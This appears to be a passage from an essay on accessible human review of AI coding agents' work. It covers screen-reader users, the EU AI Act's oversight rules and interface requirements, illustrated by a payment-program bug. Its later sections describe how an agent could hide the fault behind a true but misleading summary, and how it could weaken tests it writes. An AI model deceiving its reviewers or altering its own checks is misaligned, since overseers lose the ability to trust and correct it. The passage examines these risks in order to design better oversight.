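People still have to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the roughly twenty lines that state the main results, including some about relatives of the function in Riemann's conjecture. In two places, the condition must be "less than" rather than "less than or equal to", a one-character difference like the one in the retry rule from the download example. With the wrong symbol, the statements would be false and the checkers would reject any proof of them. A condition that was too narrow would be more dangerous, because it could leave an easier theorem whose proof the checkers would accept.

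Twenty lines are short enough to check one character at a time, by ear or in braille, so a blind mathematician could do the part of this review left to humans as thoroughly as a sighted one.

### Why most work has no such checker

A computer can check a proof because mathematicians can state exactly what it has to prove. Even for a simple program, this is harder than it sounds. A reviewer of the payment program could write this rule:

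```
Never send a payment that nobody has approved.
```

A checker with this rule would catch the agent's bug. But a program that never sent any payments would pass, so the reviewer needs another rule requiring it to send every approved payment. A program that sent each approved payment twice could pass both rules. The reviewer can't use the checker to find out which rule is missing.

Some rules that code must follow can't be found in the code itself. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for planted bugs that broke the conventions of industries such as aviation and healthcare. Every AI reviewer missed a bug in the order of medical diagnosis codes in all five attempts, while tests written from a specification caught it. This was a small experiment with one bug per function, but the misses are easy enough to explain, because code can make sense and still break a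 rule the reviewer doesn't know.

Writing the rule formally doesn't remove the need for human judgement either. In Kaufman and Murali's study, programmers had to decide whether formal statements were right, much like the people who checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the programmers accepted half of the wrong ones. Mathlib's statement was safer because experts had examined it before anyone needed it for this proof, but most programmers can't wait for that kind of scrutiny.

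For many outputs, nobody could write a complete rule. A photo description can be accurate but leave out the one thing the listener needs, and people disagree about whether a web page looks good.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

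- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and detect when something is wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

Making people aware of automation bias is a modest aim, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code and still failed to fix most of the hidden bugs. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the Act goes further and requires two people to confirm a match separately. But if both have seen the same AI suggestion, it can mislead them both.

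Article 14 usually wouldn't apply to a coding agent, because writing software isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It would apply to a recruitment system the agent helped write.

Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow EU accessibility law. It refers to two directives, one on the websites and apps of public bodies and one mainly on consumer products and services. It is less clear what this means for tools that only a private company's staff use, and many human overseers would need accessibility in those tools.

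These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before the deadline. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules. As of December 2026, providers don't yet have to comply with Article 14 or with the accessibility duty in Article 16, although the two accessibility directives already apply in their own right.

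### Status messages and colour

The European standard that supports this accessibility law, EN 301 549, takes its rules for web pages from W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Two of these rules are directly relevant to reviewing an agent's work.

The rule on status messages requires that a screen reader be able to announce a message, such as "task finished", without the user moving to it. A page fails if the message appears only as text that the screen reader can't recognise as an update. But the rule doesn't require the message to be true, so Copilot's mistaken report of a successful run, if properly announced, would have met the rule and still misled the listener.

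Under the rule on colour, a page can't use colour as the only visual way to convey information. A diff that marks old and new lines in red and green passes only if it also distinguishes them another way, such as with minus and plus signs.

None of these rules requires testing whether a reviewer can find an error. Article 14 comes closest. It requires that overseers be able to detect when something is wrong, but it sets no detection rate and doesn't require a trial with planted mistakes. An accessibility tester can apply both W3C rules without asking anyone to judge an agent's work.

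A review tool could therefore announce every message, mark every changed line with a symbol and provide a stop button, and a reviewer could still miss the payment bug. The spaces that reveal the bug are in the text, where a screen reader can find them, so the page would meet the rules even if the listener had turned off indentation reporting.

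## What the cases share and what a review interface needs

People who review by ear, by touch or through an AI's description have missed different things in eight kinds of work:

| What people checked | Channel | What they missed | What helped | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated messages and emails | Speech | Apostrophes, sound-alike words, false sender addresses | Spelling words out, spoken warnings with a bell | Small experiments |
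| Existing code | Speech, sometimes braille | Conditions further up the file | Trees and grids that say what a line is inside | Interviews, observation, three small experiments |
| Short programs in a plain editor | Speech, for blind and sighted people alike | Indentation, a bracket that moved | Hearing the whole program first, checking the cursor | A comparison of 24 people |
| Copilot's changes | Screen reader | A failed run, invented figures | Going back to the terminal | Observation and diaries of 16 people |
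| Coding agents' dialogs, replies and diffs | Screen reader, or limited sight | The latest reply, the end of a task, which lines were old | Bells, steadier text, plus and minus signs | 600 public complaints |
| Photographs | AI descriptions | Wrong and speculative claims | Comparing several descriptions | Interviews, an experiment with 15 people |
| Diagrams, web pages and 3D models | AI descriptions, code, touch | Where arrows lead, white text on white | Source text, measurements, a specific question to a colleague | Interviews, small experiments |
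| Tasks that agents did on websites and desktops | Agents' reports and sounds | Other options at the same price, dropped requirements | Pausing at real choices | Two field studies, an experiment with ten people |

The evidence for what helped is uneven. Chen, Iyer and Pavel counted the errors people found, but the evidence for the bells and steadier text in coding agents is mostly that users asked for them.

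### Four ways to miss an error

Sometimes a reviewer can reach every word, but only slowly. A listener can hear all 700 lines of a file or every step in an agent's log, but has to remember the early parts while listening to the rest. Better navigation and shorter pieces help. In *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Copilot study, one participant wanted a table of contents for long replies, and another wanted a heading for each round of the agent's fixes. Sighted people can have the same trouble. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* quotes an OpenCode user who complained that every heading in a chat reply looked the same as the body text.

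Going over the material again doesn't help when the presentation leaves something out. If the screen reader is on the wrong setting, the payment program with the lost indentation sounds correct every time the listener replays it. Some colour-blind readers likewise can't tell added lines from removed ones in a diff that relies on red and green. Gandhi lists the red underlining of syntax errors and the yellow underlining of unused functions among the cues that have not reached blind programmers. Software can fix this by putting the missing feature into words, sounds, symbols or braille.

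A blind reviewer can't perceive a photograph, a finished web page or a 3D model on a screen, and so depends on some account of it. The reviewer can check that account using source code, measurements, touch or help from other people. Kim and colleagues, who studied blind makers of 3D models, cite ImageExplorer, a system that lets people explore an image by touch in layers. Blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors with it than with captions alone, but a sceptical reviewer still has to find out which claims are wrong.

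A reviewer may also not know what the system is doing. One of Chen and colleagues' participants kept forgetting which Copilot mode he had chosen, and checking took several steps. Another selected several lines of code for Copilot to use but heard only the file name, so she couldn't tell what it had received. Status information can also be wrong, which can be worse than having none. According to Gandhi, Visual Studio 2005 gave screen readers incorrect debugging information while people edited code. A reviewer needs status messages that come from the program itself, and a way to ask for them again.

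A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. If the indentation changes on half the lines of a 400-line diff, announcing "4 space" or "8 space" each time adds 400 words, or about 80 seconds at 300 words per minute. The extra speech is worthwhile in Python, but it slows down a listener who already has too much to hear. Several AI descriptions of a change won't reveal a failed command unless at least one of the models was given the terminal output.

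### Do the lessons apply to other reviewers?

The case for learning from screen-reader users is an argument from analogy:

1. Screen-reader users review AI output through a narrowed channel.
2. They miss some errors because the channel is narrow, rather than because of their own abilities or a defect in one product.
3. People who oversee AI by voice, on a phone or across many agents also have a narrowed channel.
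4. Their channel is narrow in the same way.
5. Therefore, a design that helps screen-reader users catch these errors will probably help the other reviewers too.

The first premise is safe to accept. The second has some direct support, because Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah gave blind and sighted programmers the same editor, which skipped indentation, and both groups had to count spaces. But the second premise doesn't hold for every failure. For example, a permission dialog that loses keyboard focus is a product defect.

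The third premise stretches the idea of a narrowed channel a little. Someone with a large screen and twenty agents has all the visual features, but not enough time to use them. The fourth premise is the weakest, because these reviewers have different problems:

| Reviewer | Slow access | Missing features | Object they can't perceive | Unknown state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using a voice assistant | Yes | Yes, such as indentation and colour | Yes, until they can stop and look | Yes |
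| Person approving changes on a phone | Partly, though the text stays in place | A few, such as side-by-side diffs | No | Yes, when the app is closed |
| Person with a large screen and twenty agents | Yes, because there is so much to read | No | No | Yes, for agents they aren't watching |

The conclusion is therefore too broad. A remedy probably helps only people who have the problem it solves. The driver could use nearly everything that helps a blind programmer. The person with twenty agents needs to know which changes are unreviewed and which agents are waiting, but has little use for spoken indentation.

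A small test with sighted programmers fits this narrower conclusion. Usability ratings with LipCoder, Kim and colleagues' audio toolkit, rose from 41.2 to 68.8 out of 100 among the visually impaired programmers, but only from 62.7 to 66.7 among the sighted programmers. Neither change was statistically significant. The sighted programmers valued sound mainly where it added something, such as short summaries of errors and files, or a way to follow a long job while away from the screen.

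### Objections

Blind experts have years of practice that a driver or a phone user lacks, and some of their advantage may be hard to acquire even with practice. Ehtesham-Ul-Haque and Billah cite brain scans in which blind people used the visual cortex for other kinds of thinking. They also cite evidence that sighted people's brains adapt quickly to a temporary lack of vision, but that doesn't show that a few weeks of practice would make someone good at reviewing by ear.

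This objection is a good reason not to expect beginners to match experts' speed or memory, but it matters less for the experts' failures. If a skilled listener misses a fault because the screen reader never announces it, a beginner will almost certainly miss it too. Designers can therefore learn more from what blind experts miss than from their speed or memory.

Bad software causes many of the failures, so they are weak evidence about the limits of hearing. But developers of voice and phone interfaces for overseeing AI can make the same mistakes. Fixing a fault once may not be enough. People told Cha and colleagues that updates to AI tools often broke accessibility, with buttons gaining and losing their labels. An interface for approving an agent's actions should therefore be tested with a screen reader before every release.

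The samples are small, but a small study can be good at discovering that a problem exists. If a fault affects one user in five, a random sample of 16 people has a 97% chance of including at least one of them:

```
1 - 0.8^16 = 0.97
```

Small studies are much worse at showing which design is better. In Kim and colleagues' simplest programming tasks, the five visually impaired participants averaged 52% accuracy with their baseline tools and 96% with LipCoder, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

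A more serious objection is that most of the errors in these studies were accidents (the phishing emails are an exception), while an AI could produce work that is wrong but persuasive. Chen, Iyer and Pavel cite research in which blind users were more inclined than sighted evaluators to find AI models' answers about images plausible. Training could make the problem worse without anyone intending it, because an AI rewarded for approved changes would also be rewarded for any faults that reviewers approve because they can't hear them.

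The best defence is to use checks that don't depend on the AI's explanation. Software can report that a line's indentation has changed from eight spaces to four, however convincing the explanation is. But a persuasive explanation may still stop someone from asking for a check, so the important checks should run automatically. The studies give little idea of how well even automatic checks would work against a capable AI that was trying to deceive its reviewers.

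Finally, treating blind people as stand-ins for distracted drivers can mean neglecting blind people's own needs. Alharbi and colleagues argue that AI systems often make blind people's verification work invisible, and report that blind people wanted ways to contest and improve the AI's output directly. Some of Cha and colleagues' participants had built tools in their own time to get round inaccessible software. One had such a poor first experience with a tool that they had "zero interest" in trying it again.

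Screen-reader users' problems are worth fixing even if nobody else benefits. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends including an accessibility statement in any organisation's rollout plan, because a tool that a colleague can't use has been deployed only "to some people". When preferences conflict, blind reviewers have a stronger claim, because a sighted colleague who finds a sound annoying can turn it off and look at the screen. Blind people should be paid to help design and test these interfaces.

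### Seven requirements for a review interface

In this table, "tested" means that researchers measured people's performance with something similar, though not necessarily when reviewing an agent's work. "Recommended" means that participants asked for the feature, or that researchers proposed it in response to their complaints. "Inferred" means that the feature follows from the failures but was neither tested nor recommended.

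| Requirement | What the reviewer gets | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Structured overview | A list of files and changes to move through, with what each line is inside | Tested on existing code |
| Count of unreviewed changes | "Seven changes, three not reviewed" | Recommended by participants |
| Old and new versions heard separately | A key that switches between two continuous versions | Recommended by participants |
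| Consequences before details | What the change affects, then the lines themselves | Inferred |
| State on demand | A key that says whether the agent is working, waiting, finished or stopped by an error | Recommended by participants |
| Actions beside the content | Approve, reject and undo from the place where the person is reading | Recommended by participants |
| Independent checks | Tests, measurements or descriptions from other sources | Tested on image descriptions and web pages |

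An overview should be short, with more detail available on request. Kim and colleagues concluded this from their work on LipCoder, but LipCoder is a toolkit with 17 features, so we can't tell from its results how much the summaries helped.

Users should be able to check the agent's state without constant announcements. One participant in Cha and colleagues' study wanted information "when I want it, not when the AI thinks I want it". Chen and colleagues propose a shortcut that reports what the assistant is doing and what it needs from the user, along with a "do not disturb" mode that interrupts only when the user has to act.

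Actions need to be close to the content they affect. Copilot's undo button was beside the user's message rather than Copilot's reply. One participant, who rarely went back to his own messages, told Chen and colleagues that he might have noticed the button if it had been in the reply. A key also needs to do the same thing everywhere. Ctrl+Enter accepted a code change in the chat panel but opened a list of suggestions in the editor, so a reviewer who loses track of where they are could approve a change by accident.

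Stating consequences first is harder because something has to work them out. Telling the agent to mention anything important is unlikely to be enough. Peng and colleagues tested a web agent that was given three examples and told to pause whenever the user's preference was unclear. It paused at the right step in 18.0% of the tasks that needed a pause. Their own agent, Morae, which works through specific questions before each step, did so in 65.6%. For code, ordinary software can calculate some consequences directly, such as which conditions no longer apply to a line.

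Independent checks are the best supported of the seven. In Chen, Iyer and Pavel's experiment, the summary of nine descriptions helped most with charts, maps and poor photographs, where the number of incorrect claims people found rose from 7 to 56. For questions of taste, the number rose from 0 to 7. Some of the increase came from having more claims to check.

Different models can also make the same mistakes. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk a little by using one company's model to operate the website and another company's for an optional check of the result. The interface should also show what each check didn't cover. Kim and colleagues cite Seamful XAI, a framework for strategically revealing an AI system's limitations so that people can adjust how much they rely on it.

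Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers, blind or sighted, catch more errors in an agent's work when the interface meets all seven requirements. If a new interface raised the share of faults caught from 40% to 60%, a test would need about 100 people per interface, each reviewing one faulty change, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The test should also include correct changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

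### The payment change as an approval request

Suppose a blind programmer has asked an agent to tidy the payment program, and the agent proposes the change with the lost indentation. An approval request that met the requirements might sound like this:

```
Approval needed to edit payments dot py. Approving saves the file but doesn't run it.
Change 1 of 1, not reviewed. Line 4 is no longer inside "if payment dot approved".
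Old: 8 space, send underscore payment left paren payment right paren.
New: 4 space, send underscore payment left paren payment right paren.
1, approve. 2, reject. 3, hear the whole loop. 4, run the approval test.
```

The request is 67 words, so it takes about 13 seconds to hear at 300 words per minute. A beginner listening at 175 words per minute would need 23 seconds. The warning about line 4 comes in the first half, before the details of the code, and the listener doesn't have to remember where the "if" began.

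None of this text comes from the agent. The editor has the file name and the number of changes. A parser, which is software that works out a program's structure, needs no information about payments to list what surrounds line 4 in each version and report that the "if" is gone.

A plain voice may suit an approval request better than an expressive one. Kim and colleagues' participants preferred a consistent synthetic voice to a more natural one whose intonation changed with the content, which was like text "constantly changing its font". A change of tone could also suggest a meaning that nobody intended.

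On a 40-cell braille display with one cell per character, the request could begin with this line:

```
ln4 outside if payment.approved 1ok 2no
```

This takes up 39 cells. It leaves out the file name, the count and the code, which the reader reaches by pressing the display's button. The old line takes 30 cells, including its minus sign and eight spaces, and the new one takes 26, including its plus sign and four spaces, so each fits on the display.

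Putting "ok" on the first line saves time but lets someone approve the change without reading the code. For a program that sends money, it might be better to offer approval only after the reader has reached the new line. The spoken request also has to be complete without braille. One of Cha and colleagues' participants said a braille display can cost around R$20,000 (about $4,000) in Brazil, which they couldn't justify spending.

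The parser can warn about harmless changes. If an agent reorganises 400 lines, dozens of them may move from one block to another for good reasons, and the reviewer could start to ignore the warnings. The parser would also raise a false alarm if the agent had moved the approval check into the part of the program that sends the money.

### How the agent's summary could hide the fault

A listener in a hurry might prefer a summary from the agent, such as this one:

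```
Tidied the payment loop. It checks approval, logs the payment and sends it.
```

This sounds like a description of the correct program, but it also fits the faulty one, which checks approval, logs approved payments and sends them. The summary leaves out that the faulty program also sends unapproved payments. It is only 13 words long, takes less than three seconds to hear, and sounds more helpful than a list of spaces and brackets.

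The agent could write this summary by mistake. If it wrongly believes that the last line is still inside the "if", it will describe the program it meant to write, and it may repeat the mistake when asked whether the change is safe. A deceptive agent could use the same summary, and every statement in it would be true.

A simple test exposes the fault. It uses two payments, one approved and one not, and replaces the code that sends money with code that only records which payments it would have sent:

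| | Approved payment | Unapproved payment |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Sent once | Not sent |
| Old version | Sent once | Not sent |
| Agent's version | Sent once | Sent once |

The editor can run this test automatically and announce, "Approval test failed: sent one payment without approval." The listener doesn't have to notice any indentation or judge the agent's explanation. The test also catches a program that sends nothing or sends the approved payment twice.

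The agent shouldn't write this test or be able to change it. A test that used only approved payments would pass with both versions, and "all tests pass" would then make the summary more convincing. The programmer can write the test before giving the agent the task, or have a colleague write it. If the agent has moved the approval check and the program still works, the parser will give a warning but the test will pass. The programmer then needs to listen to the new check before approving the change, because two payments can't show that it works for every kind.
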